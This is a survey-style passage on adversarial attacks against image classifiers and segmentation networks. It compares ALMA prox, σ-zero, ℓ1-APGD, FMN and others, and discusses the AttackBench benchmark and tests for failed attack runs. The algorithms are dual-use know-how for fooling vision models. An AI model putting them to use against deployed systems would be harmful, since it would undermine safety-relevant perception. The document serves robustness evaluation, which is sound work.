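A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or car, to every pixel. An attack on the whole image has to change all of these predictions at once. The street photographs in the Cityscapes dataset have 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, so an attack has to satisfy about two million misclassification constraints, compared with one for an image classifier. Carlini and Wagner's search can't handle this many constraints because it adjusts only a single weight.

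In 2022, Rony and colleagues combined ALMA's multipliers with a proximal step in an ℓ∞ attack called ALMA prox. Each pixel has its own multiplier. The attack counts as successful once 99% of the labelled pixels are misclassified, so it gradually drops the 1% of constraints that are hardest to satisfy. Otherwise, the multipliers for those constraints would keep growing and enlarge the perturbation. A scaling factor shared by all constraints rises slightly when too few pixels are misclassified and falls otherwise.

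Rony and colleagues' proximal operator handles the ℓ∞ norm and the box together, whereas PDPGD applies its operator first and then clips, which can give a different result. For example, with (0.20, 0.15) and λ = 0.1 again, if the first entry can rise by only 0.05, PDPGD's operator gives (0.125, 0.125) and clipping then gives (0.05, 0.125). The joint operator gives (0.05, 0.05), because the box already limits the first entry to 0.05 and the norm penalty can act on the second alone. They find the common level with a search that takes at most 29 quick steps and no passes through the network. They also use the same rescaling in the gradient step and the operator, which avoids the mismatch they criticise in PDPGD.

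They adapted PDPGD, FMN and PGD to the task and added DAG, an older segmentation attack that accumulates gradients until enough pixels are wrong. PDPGD, FMN and ALMA prox each ran for 500 iterations. The table gives median ℓ∞ norms in units of one 8-bit level (1/255). Both datasets, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC (everyday objects), use the same network design, DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50. In the targeted tests, the attack had to produce a chosen segmentation. "Failed" means at least half of the attacks did not succeed.

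| Attack | Pascal VOC, untargeted | Cityscapes, untargeted | Cityscapes, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| PDPGD | 0.73 | 1.06 | 14.51 |
| FMN | 0.46 | 1.97 | Failed |
| DAG, better step size | 5.23 | 5.95 | 10.96 |
| PGD with binary search, best variant | 4.42 | 17.75 | 3.49 |

In the untargeted Cityscapes test, ALMA prox needed less than a quarter of PDPGD's perturbation and took almost the same time, about 160 seconds per image. On a network trained for robustness, ALMA prox's median perturbation for untargeted Cityscapes attacks was 0.81 levels, and the next best attack's was 17.

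PDPGD's weights lie on a simplex, so their total is fixed, and dropping some constraints changes the relative weights of the others. Rony and colleagues observed that the weights then oscillated, and PDPGD did better when it kept all the labelled pixels. ALMA's multipliers are independent, so dropping one doesn't affect the others.

None of these attacks rounds its images to 256 levels. Rounding would erase more than half of ALMA prox's untargeted perturbations for this network, because they are smaller than half a level.

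## 2024–2026: faster attacks for sparse perturbations

FMN and the primal-dual attacks outperformed other attacks most in ℓ0 and ℓ1, but later work showed that their sparse perturbations were far from minimal. In 2024, σ-zero, an attack built only for ℓ0, changed roughly half as many entries as FMN with the same number of passes through the network. In ℓ1, progress came from handling the box constraint correctly. A study from October 2026 tested whether ℓ1 attacks need large changes at all.

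### Why sparse perturbations stayed hard to find

The ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient, and minimizing it exactly is NP-hard in general. FMN and PDPGD therefore take an ordinary gradient step and then set the small changes to zero.

Deleting entries can discard useful directions. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) describes a fixed-budget attack that scores every pixel and changes only those with the highest scores. If its gradient passes only through the selected pixels, the scores of the others never improve. A second version updates all the scores as if every pixel were selected, which explores more widely but matches the current perturbation less closely.

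The gradient also predicts the effect of a large change poorly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the predicted effect of changing one more pixel with the true effect on the margin. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks.

The box limits how much each entry can contribute. If the first pixel in the two-pixel classifier with L = 1 − 4δ₁ − 3δ₂ starts at 0.9, it can rise by only 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.6. The second pixel can rise by 0.5, which is enough to cross the boundary on its own. The sparsest solution therefore uses the pixel with the smaller gradient. With a radius of one entry, FMN never finds this solution because its gradient step always changes the first pixel more. The projection keeps only that pixel, and clipping then cuts its change back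 to 0.1.

Papers also differ in whether they count pixels or colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 colour values, and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) states its training budget as either 120 pixels or 360 values. Changing 12 values may affect from 4 to 12 pixels. Matyasko and Chau counted pixels, whereas the σ-zero results below are counts of values, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

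### σ-zero: a smooth count and a moving threshold

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the ℓ0 count with a smooth function. Each entry contributes

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

which is near 1 for a large change and near 0 for a small one. The parameter σ sets where the transition lies, since a change of √σ counts as one half. A smaller σ brings the sum closer to the true count but makes the transition steeper. Cinà and colleagues used σ = 0.001, which gives these values:

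| Change to the entry | Contribution to the count | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smooth count has a steep slope for small changes and an almost flat one for large changes, so the attack can make a few large changes with little added penalty for their size. The ℓ1 norm has the same slope everywhere. But the slope of the smooth count approaches zero as a change shrinks to zero, so gradient steps leave many tiny changes behind, which σ-zero removes with a threshold τ.

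The attack starts from δ = 0, with a step size η of 1 and τ = 0.3, and repeats five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of max(L, 0) plus the smooth count divided by the number of entries.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, and move δ a distance η against it.
3. Clip the image to the box.
4. Set every change smaller than τ to zero.
5. Raise τ by 0.01η if the network now misclassifies the image, and lower it by the same amount otherwise.

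The step size η decays on a cosine schedule, and τ changes by smaller amounts as η shrinks. σ-zero returns the misclassified image with the fewest changed entries that it found. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass.

When the first pixel starts at 0.9, σ-zero succeeds in one iteration. Clipping reduces the step of (1, 0.75) to (0.1, 0.5), and the threshold then sets the first change to zero. The order matters here because FMN, unlike σ-zero, picks its entries before it clips.

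With both pixels at 0.5, the attack takes three iterations. The first ends at the perturbation (0.5, 0.5), which makes the network misclassify the image. The margin term is now zero, so only the smooth count has a gradient. This gradient is the same for both entries, and the second iteration overshoots to (−0.5, −0.5), where the network classifies the image correctly. The third adds about 1 to the first entry and 0.75 to the second, giving (0.5, 0.25). The threshold then sets the second entry to zero, and the image is still misclassified with only the first pixel changed.

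This alternation replaces Carlini and Wagner's penalty weight, and it depends on the normalisation in step 2. On a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient of the smooth count at a change of 0.5 is only 0.016/3,072, or about 0.000005. Without rescaling, the attack would hardly shrink such a change after a success. The large first steps also matter because an unchanged entry has to pass the threshold in a single step, as with PDPGD's ℓ0 operator. Once η is below τ, the set of changed entries can only shrink, unless τ falls first.

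### Which parts of σ-zero matter

Cinà and colleagues tested the attack with parts removed one at a time. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 perturbations, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 input values. The median rose to 3,070 without the threshold τ and to 65 without gradient normalisation. Keeping τ fixed at its starting value left the median at 32, and on a second network raised it only from 20 to 21. Adapting τ therefore made little difference, at least when the gradient was normalised, so their conclusion that every component is essential is too strong for that part of the attack.

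The exact value of σ also matters little. On one CIFAR-10 network, values from 0.000001 to 0.01 all gave medians of 12 or 13. None of the tests replaced the smooth count with another sparse penalty, such as ℓ1, so they don't show how much this function contributes.

### σ-zero against other minimum-norm attacks

The main experiments covered two MNIST, ten CIFAR-10 and six ImageNet networks, using the full test sets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 images for ImageNet. Each attack ran for 1,000 iterations with its default settings, and σ-zero used the same settings throughout. The table gives the median number of changed values for eight of the networks. For Brendel–Bethge, it shows the better result from two ways of choosing the starting image, except on ImageNet, where only one was run.

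| Network | σ-zero | Brendel–Bethge | FMN | PDPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on DDN's images | 16 | 18 | 29 | 38 |
| MNIST, trained with TRADES | 9 | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 7 | 7 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ | 11 | 16 | 26 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 | 15 | 17 | 33 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 | 32 | 34 | 52 | 75 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 5 | 7 | 12 | – |
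| ImageNet, transformer trained against ℓ∞ | 23 | 31 | 58 | – |

By changing at most 24 values, σ-zero fooled the CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations on 76.5% of the images, compared with 66.0% for Brendel–Bethge, 48.9% for FMN and 26.8% for PDPGD. These figures include images that the network misclassifies without an attack. With no limit on the number of changes, all four attacks succeeded on every image, but Brendel–Bethge had to be given a starting image and succeeded on only 14.7% when it had to find its own.

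Brendel–Bethge came closest to σ-zero in sparsity but took far longer, especially on large images. The next table shows the computation per image on the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and the undefended ImageNet network, with peak memory for a batch of 32 or 16 images.

| Attack | Queries | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 2,000 | 0.73 s, 1.5 GB | 1.18 s, 0.8 GB |
| FMN | 2,000 | 0.59 s, 1.3 GB | 0.73 s, 0.7 GB |
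| PDPGD | 2,000 | 0.64 s, 1.3 GB | – |
| Brendel–Bethge | 2,010 | 4.68 s, 1.6 GB | 231.67 s, 0.7 GB |

σ-zero's lead is less clear in short runs. After 100 iterations, another attack had a smaller median on six of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, usually Brendel–Bethge by one or two values. FMN was slightly ahead on the undefended network (8 against 9), but on the ℓ1-trained one it found an adversarial example for only 44% of the images. σ-zero still succeeded on all of them.

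### Fixed budgets, and a later test with pixels

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with attacks that look for any error within a set number of changes, including Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS, a random search that uses only the network's scores. They stopped σ-zero as soon as it met that limit, and gave Sparse-RS twice as many steps because it makes no backward passes. By their count, σ-zero did best on 17 of 18 networks. On the ImageNet transformer, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% of the images with at most 100 changed values, compared with 66.3% for the better version of Sparse-PGD.

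Longer runs helped Sparse-RS, a random search, more than σ-zero. On the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, with at most 24 values changed, taking five times as many steps raised Sparse-RS's success rate from 72.5% to 82.9% and σ-zero's from 77.1% to 80.9%.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested σ-zero under harder conditions in November 2026, with 10,000 iterations and budgets counted in pixels. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness, σ-zero lowered robust accuracy to 19–37% with 20 pixels, while an ensemble of sparse attacks lowered it to 5–14%. σ-zero is not designed to concentrate its changes in the same pixels, which may explain part of this gap. On ImageNet, with 50 pixels, σ-zero beat the ensemble or came within 1.3 points of it on three robust convolutional networks, but trailed it by 9 points on the transformer.

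The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), combines the two approaches. At each step it swaps some changed pixels for others, using the gradient to guide the choice, and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. When GRS accepted every swap, robust accuracy was 9 to 29 points higher. The full attack came within one point of the ensemble, or beat it, on 17 of 18 main settings, using less than half the ensemble's maximum computation. GRS needs a pixel budget, so an evaluator who wants the smallest number of changed pixels would have to run it several times.

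### ℓ1: the ball and the box together

An ℓ1 perturbation must stay within the ℓ1 ball and keep the image inside the box of valid pixel values. Earlier versions of PGD for ℓ1 projected onto the ball and then clipped to the box. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that this can make parts of the permitted region hard to reach.

For example, in the two-pixel classifier with the first pixel at 0.9, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation is (0.1, 0.2), with a norm of 0.3. Suppose an attack with this radius steps to (0.4, 0.3). Projecting onto the ball subtracts 0.2 from each entry and gives (0.2, 0.1). Clipping then gives (0.1, 0.1), which uses only two thirds of the radius and leaves a margin of 0.3. Another step of the same size leads back to the same point, so the attack is stuck. Smaller steps would bring the attack closer to the boundary but not across it.

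The exact projection onto the intersection also subtracts one common amount from all entries, but it applies each entry's limit before adding up the entries. Here it subtracts 0.1, which leaves 0.3 and 0.2, and then the first entry's limit reduces 0.3 to 0.1, giving (0.1, 0.2), which is on the boundary. Finding the common amount requires sorting the entries, which takes O(d log d) time, the same as the projection onto the ball alone. FMN still projects first and clips afterwards.

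The box also spreads the best step over more entries. As in FAB's ℓ1 projection, the step moves entries to their limits in order of gradient size, largest first, until it has used the whole radius. Croce and Hein calculated that the best step changes about 25 entries on average for a radius of 12 and an image of roughly CIFAR-10 size with random pixel values.

The fixed-budget attack ℓ1-APGD uses the exact projection and adapts how many entries it changes. It starts with the 20% of entries that have the largest gradients. At regular checkpoints, it resets the number of entries to two thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far. If this number has nearly stopped falling, the attack shortens its steps. Otherwise, it returns to the initial step size and restarts from the best point. Because good regions are easier to find in a larger ball, the attack spends the first 30% of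 its iterations at three times the allowed radius, the next 30% at twice the radius, and the remaining 40% at the radius itself.

Croce and Hein tested 12 CIFAR-10 networks at radius 12, and the table averages robust accuracy over 11 of them. "Short" means 100 iterations, or nine rounds of 100 iterations for the elastic-net attack. "Long" means ten runs of 100 iterations for the first three attacks, 1,000 iterations for ALMA, and nine rounds of 1,000 iterations for elastic-net.

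| Attack | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD | 32.9% | 29.5% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| SLIDE (earlier ℓ1 version of PGD) | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| Elastic-net | 39.7% | 37.8% |
| ALMA | 42.6% | 35.1% |
| FAB, targeted | 43.7% | – |

The advantage of ℓ1-APGD is largest in short runs and nearly disappears against Brendel–Bethge in long ones. On the twelfth network, which masks its gradients, ℓ1-APGD left robust accuracy at 41.4%, while a random search that uses no gradients lowered it to 20.2%.

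### Do ℓ1 attacks need a few large changes?

An ℓ1 radius limits the total change but not how an attack distributes it, which also depends on the algorithm. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that, on most networks, ℓ1-APGD changed more entries than another attack using a norm with p = 1.01.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (October 2026) tested ℓ1 attacks with a cap on how much any entry may change. They added the cap to ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN, and after every step projected onto the intersection of the ℓ1 ball, the cap and the valid pixel range. The ℓ1 budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet, with 100 steps per attack. For each attack and network, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's successes.

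On six ordinary networks, all 18 combinations met this standard with a cap of 32/255 or less, and the median cap was 8/255. For ℓ1-APGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%. Under that cap, an attack has to change at least 1,275 entries to use its full budget, compared with as few as 20 without the cap.

Shirian and colleagues reran uncapped ℓ1-APGD on the same ResNet-50, using the exact norm of each capped perturbation. The median largest change was 0.457, compared with 0.016 under the cap, so the capped attacks' smaller changes were not simply the result of using less of the budget.

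The attack has to apply the cap during its search. On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, FMN succeeded on 92% of the images when it did this, but on only 4% when its perturbations were clipped to the cap after an uncapped search. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, so shrinking the perturbation almost at all makes the network classify the image correctly again. For ℓ1-APGD, which does not minimise the norm, clipping afterwards gave 47%, also compared with 92%.

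In some cases the cap raised the success rate. On an ImageNet transformer, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of the images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful perturbations. On the ResNet-50, running the attack five times instead of once reduced a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2. An attack that favours a few large changes can therefore overestimate robustness when it has few steps. FMN also did better with a loose cap on the ResNet-50, but its capped version used the exact projection and its ordinary version did not, so the cap may not be the cause.

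Results were mixed on networks trained for robustness. The median cap was 64/255 over eight combinations, but on two transformers trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, ℓ1-APGD lost more than 5% of its successes at every cap tested. Some of these figures are based on few images. For example, SLIDE succeeded on only about 44 images against the ImageNet transformer, so 5% of its successes is about two images.

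Spare budget probably explains much of the difference. In the two-pixel example with both pixels at 0.5, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation is (0.25, 0). A cap of 0.2 raises the minimum norm to 0.267 because the second pixel must also change. The capped attack therefore succeeds with a budget of 0.3 but not with 0.25. Uncapped attacks succeeded on most images for the ordinary networks, so many of them must have had budget to spare. Doubling the budget also led to a tighter cap in 10 of the 18 combinations and never to a looser one. A minimum-norm attack tries to leave no budget unused, so it still has to allow large changes to individual pixels to find the smallest ℓ1 perturbation.

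## 2024–2025: comparing the attacks at equal cost with AttackBench

Each of these attacks beat its rivals in its own paper, but the papers used different networks, tuning, restarts and numbers of steps. Carlini and Wagner's attack could take up to 90,000 steps per image in ALMA's comparison but only 2,250 in FMN's. AttackBench, a benchmark that Cinà and colleagues released in 2024 and published in April 2025, tests every attack on the same networks and images, with the same number of passes.

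AttackBench also replaces the usual measures, success rate and median perturbation size. A success rate describes only one radius, and the median does not reflect how well an attack does on the harder half of the images, so an attack can fail on 49% of the images without changing its median. Neither measure shows how much smaller the perturbations could have been.

### One run under the cap

AttackBench uses five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, including one undefended network in each group. Of the other four CIFAR-10 networks, one has certified robustness, one was trained to be less confident on adversarial images, one was trained on adversarial examples with extra data augmentation, and one is a "k-winners-take-all" (k-WTA) network, which keeps only the largest values in each layer. Cinà and colleagues included the k-WTA network because it masks its gradients.

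Each attack may make up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image in total, or 1,000 steps if it makes one of each per step. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the cap, the wrapper reports every further input as correctly classified and returns zero gradients, so the attack can finish running but can't improve its result. The wrapper also saves the closest misclassified image it has received, in case the attack returns a worse one.

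Cinà and colleagues ran each attack with its original code and default settings, except Carlini and Wagner's, which they shortened so that its whole search for a weight fits under the cap.

Fixed-budget attacks need a search over radii. In ℓ∞ the search starts at 1/255 and doubles the radius after a failure or halves it after a success, until it has one radius that fails and one that works. It then repeatedly halves the interval between them. If the true distance is 3/255, the attack fails at 1/255 and 2/255 and succeeds at 4/255. The remaining seven of the ten search steps narrow the interval to about 0.00006. Each step runs the attack for about 100 iterations.

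### From distances to a score

The robustness–perturbation curve shows robust accuracy at every radius ε. It starts at the network's ordinary accuracy ρ and drops each time ε passes the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation the attack found for another image. A stronger attack produces a lower curve.

For the reference curve, AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image. Let ε₀ be the radius at which this curve reaches zero, which is the distance of the hardest image. If A is the area under an attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the reference curve, the optimality score on that network is

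(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

(The formula in the published version has ρ(ε₀) instead of ρ. The surrounding text and the extended version make clear that it should be the ordinary accuracy.)

The score is easier to interpret image by image. Each correctly classified image contributes a saving, ε₀ minus the distance the attack found, or zero if the distance is larger than ε₀. The score is the attack's total saving divided by the reference's. Here is an example with invented distances for three images, all correctly classified at first:

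| | Attack A | Attack B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Image 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Image 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total saving (ε₀ = 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Optimality score | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

Attack A saves 0.6 on the first image, 0.2 on the second and nothing on the third. The areas give the same result. The area under A's curve is 0.533 and the area under the reference curve is 0.467, in a box of area 0.8. Subtracting each from 0.8 leaves 0.267 and 0.333, so the score is 0.267/0.333, or about 0.8.

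The third image sets ε₀ but adds nothing to any saving, so A would still score 0.8 even if it had failed on that image completely. If the third image were harder, with a reference distance of 1.6 that neither attack beat, A's score would rise to 0.92 and B's to 0.96 with no change on the other two images. A one-point gap therefore doesn't mean the same thing on different networks. AttackBench nevertheless ranks the attacks by a global score, which is the average of their scores over the networks.

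### The rankings

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images, but ran only 35 of the implementations on ImageNet. They report 815 configurations, but the runs they list for each norm and dataset add up to 650.

The table gives global scores in percent for the attacks in this reference and their main rivals. APGD-T runs APGD towards several target classes and keeps the best result. For attacks outside the CIFAR-10 top five, the scores are averages of the per-network results in the extended version. A dash means the attack was outside the ImageNet top five or did not run on ImageNet. The times are for the slowest CIFAR-10 network, apparently for one batch of 128 images.

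| Norm | Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Passes, CIFAR-10 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | 99.8 | 1,998 | 292 |
| ℓ0 | FMN | 85.3 | 87.5 | 2,000 | 279 |
| ℓ0 | PDPGD | 39.3 | 53.6 | 1,826 | 280 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | 97.3 | 1,990 | 280 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ1-APGD | 90.9 | 98.0 | 1,530 | 892 |
| ℓ1 | FMN | 90.4 | – | 2,000 | 276 |
| ℓ1 | ALMA | 70 | 92.5 | 1,846 | 277 |
| ℓ1 | FAB | 67 | – | 1,829 | 288 |
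| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9 | 98.6 | 1,996 | 278 |
| ℓ2 | APGD | 92.9 | 95.9 | 1,530 | 709 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD | 91.7 | – | 1,988 | 280 |
| ℓ2 | FMN | 90.8 | 97.1 | 1,996 | 275 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 81.8 | – | 1,826 | 262 |
| ℓ2 | ALMA | 76.0 | – | 1,986 | 281 |
| ℓ2 | PDPGD | 75.9 | – | 1,924 | 282 |
| ℓ2 | FAB | 75.4 | – | 1,732 | 288 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD-T | 97.6 | 99.2 | 1,213 | 626 |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD | 90.8 | 98.2 | 1,984 | 285 |
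| ℓ∞ | FMN | 90.4 | 98.2 | 1,992 | 275 |
| ℓ∞ | FAB | 78.3 | – | 1,763 | 289 |

In ℓ2, DDN, the oldest of the fast attacks, came first on both datasets, although it tied with APGD on CIFAR-10 and its lead over PDGD and FMN was small. In ℓ∞, four fixed-budget attacks beat every minimum-norm attack on CIFAR-10, but the gap nearly disappeared on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result shows that running a good fixed-budget attack at ten radii is not necessarily wasteful, even with only about 100 steps per radius.

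The low scores of FAB and ALMA come mostly from one or two networks, as the ℓ2 scores for each network show:

| Attack | Undefended | Certified | Less confident | k-WTA | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 |
| PDGD | 97.9 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 96.8 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 |
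| PDPGD | 90.1 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 68.5 |

FAB found an adversarial example for 98% of the images on the k-WTA network, but hardly any were close to the original. FAB relies on a linear approximation of the decision boundary, which is of little use where the gradients are noisy. Every version of DeepFool, which relies on the same approximation, scored below 1.3 on this network. Without this network, FAB's ℓ2 average would be 94.0, second only to DDN's 95.3. The choice between DDN and FAB therefore depends largely on whether the network might mask its gradients, which evaluators often don't know beforehand.

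ALMA had the best ℓ2 score on the augmented network and tied for the best on the undefended one, but was unreliable on two other networks. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, it ranked above FMN, whereas in the ALMA paper FMN had a much smaller median. The two studies used different networks and treated failures differently. FMN failed on 6% of the ImageNet images in the ALMA paper, which hardly affects a median but lowers an optimality score.

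PDPGD's results vary most by norm. It led in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, but in ℓ2 it scored 16 points below the simpler PDGD. The proximal step evidently helps where the norm has corners, and ℓ2 has one only at zero. In ℓ0, PDPGD was far behind both σ-zero and FMN.

Cinà and colleagues point out that nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient, so its original length doesn't determine the step, and that none of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size. Both observations fit the history of DDN and FMN, but many weaker attacks also rescale the gradient, and the benchmark doesn't vary one component at a time.

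*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a December 2025 summary by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, still reports 102 implementations and nine networks, and names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the consistently best attacks. For PDPGD, that holds only in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The online leaderboard stores the best distance for every image, so it can accept new attacks without rerunning the old ones, and its order can change at any time.

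### The same attack in different libraries

The same attack can score differently in different libraries. FMN's average ℓ2 score on CIFAR-10 was 90.8 in AdvLib (Adversarial Library) and 53.9 in Foolbox, although the two versions did equally well in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Nobody has published the reason for the ℓ2 gap. In ℓ0, Foolbox's FMN crashed during the projection.

AdvLib has two versions of DDN. "DDN-NQ" scored 92.9, the same as Foolbox's version, and plain DDN scored 88.5. "NQ" probably stands for "no quantisation", meaning that the attack doesn't round its images to 256 levels. If so, DDN's first place in ℓ2 comes from the version that skips rounding, and the version that produces valid image files would rank below FMN. The difference was largest on the network trained to be less confident, where DDN-NQ scored 98.0 and plain DDN scored 82.4.

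Some differences come from default settings rather than mistakes. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), APGD starts from five random points instead of one. The extra starts use up the allowed passes before the search reaches small radii, and the ℓ1 score falls from 90.9 to about 26. An evaluator who needs only one radius and has no limit on passes might prefer five starts.

The loss function also affects an attack's score. For ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, AdvLib's implementation of APGD scored 95.9, while the original implementation scored 36.2. Cinà and colleagues noticed that AdvLib uses the logit ratio loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy. But the original tied for first place on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, so a default loss that works on one dataset can fail on another.

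APGD's long running time is also partly due to its implementation. On the augmented CIFAR-10 network in ℓ2, the original took 709 seconds and AdvLib's version took 277, with almost the same score. During the search, each image in a batch soon needs its own radius, and only AdvLib's fixed-budget attacks accept one per image.

FAB's original code and ART's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack both compute the gradients of two class scores separately and subtract them. This takes two backward passes, while computing the gradient of the difference would take only one. The TorchAttacks version of FAB crashes for ℓ1 because one of its functions has no code for that norm.

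The Brendel–Bethge attack ranked near the bottom, although it was one of the strongest in FMN's comparison. The original code crashes unless every starting image is misclassified. Foolbox's version found adversarial examples for only 38% of the CIFAR-10 images in ℓ2, even counting images the networks already misclassified. As in the tests of σ-zero, the attack did poorly when it had to find its own starting images, so its low rank is weak evidence of how well it follows the boundary from a good start.

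### Six signs of a failed run

AttackBench can show that an implementation is weak in general, but an evaluator also needs to know whether a particular run has failed. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic tests in 2022:

| Sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the derivative of the faulty component with the identity |
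| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The last point is correctly classified, but an earlier one was not | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | In the last ten steps, the lowest loss so far still fell by 1% or more of its total range | Take more or larger steps |
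| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute network but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The evaluator runs the first two tests on ten images before the attack, because masked gradients would make a full run pointless. The next three tests use the results of the full run. If the attack fails and none of the tests explains why, the evaluator runs it on ten images without a limit.

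Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the PGD code of four of the most widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks. Minimum-norm attacks normally avoid it by returning the smallest successful perturbation, and their runs already include the sixth test. The test for incomplete optimisation fits them less well, because the loss of an attack such as DDN keeps rising and falling around the boundary. Applying the test to the smallest norm found so far would make more sense.

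The tests came from work on fixed-budget attacks. Pintor and colleagues repeated the evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, then corrected the problems the tests had flagged. The table gives robust accuracy in percent and includes APGD's results under both of its losses for comparison.

| Defence | Original evaluation | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
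| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-WTA | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Diverse ensemble | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial-image detector | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Rejection of unusual inputs | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

None of the tests gave a warning on two networks whose evaluations were already sound, one undefended and one trained on adversarial examples.

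Each of APGD's losses did badly on at least one network. Cross-entropy failed on the distilled network, whose high confidence made the gradients vanish. The logit ratio did badly on the last defence, which gives all classes nearly equal scores on unusual inputs, making the ratio's denominator nearly zero. ALMA uses the same ratio, which might explain its poor ℓ2 score on the network trained to be less confident. In ℓ1, both versions of APGD-T also did worse on that network than ℓ1-APGD did with cross-entropy, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

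A warning can be hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six further defences and concluded that all six evaluations are unreliable, because the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images for each defence. It failed on all ten for the defence that lowers confidence on adversarial images. In AttackBench, APGD with a search over radii succeeded on every image for a network with this kind of training, so the earlier failure probably came from how the attack ran. Pintor and colleagues also stress that a stronger attack may exist even if no test gives a warning.

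### What could change the order

The optimality score measures how close an attack comes to the best result in the pool, which may be far from the true minimum. The k-WTA network is the clearest example. Pintor and colleagues reduced its robust accuracy to 9% by averaging the loss over 2,000 random points, which would exhaust AttackBench's cap before the attack finished one step. AttackBench also leaves out gradient-free attacks, which do better on this network. APGD's ℓ2 score of 95.8 on the k-WTA network therefore doesn't show that its perturbations are nearly minimal.

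Adding a better attack to the comparison can reverse the order of two existing ones. In the invented example, suppose a third attack reaches image 3 at a distance of 0.35. Image 2 is then the hardest, so ε₀ falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Attack A now saves 0.2 on the first image and attack B saves 0.1, while neither saves anything on the others. The reference saves 0.25, so A now leads with a score of 0.8 to B's 0.4, although neither attack has changed. Such a reversal is less likely with thousands of images, but a few very robust images can still determine ε₀.

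The cap favours attacks whose steps need few passes. On most networks, FAB made about 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes in ℓ2, or 180 iterations with nine gradients each, one per wrong class, while DDN made 1,000 iterations. A higher cap would allow FAB and Carlini and Wagner's attack more iterations, while a lower one would probably hurt ALMA, which does badly in short runs.

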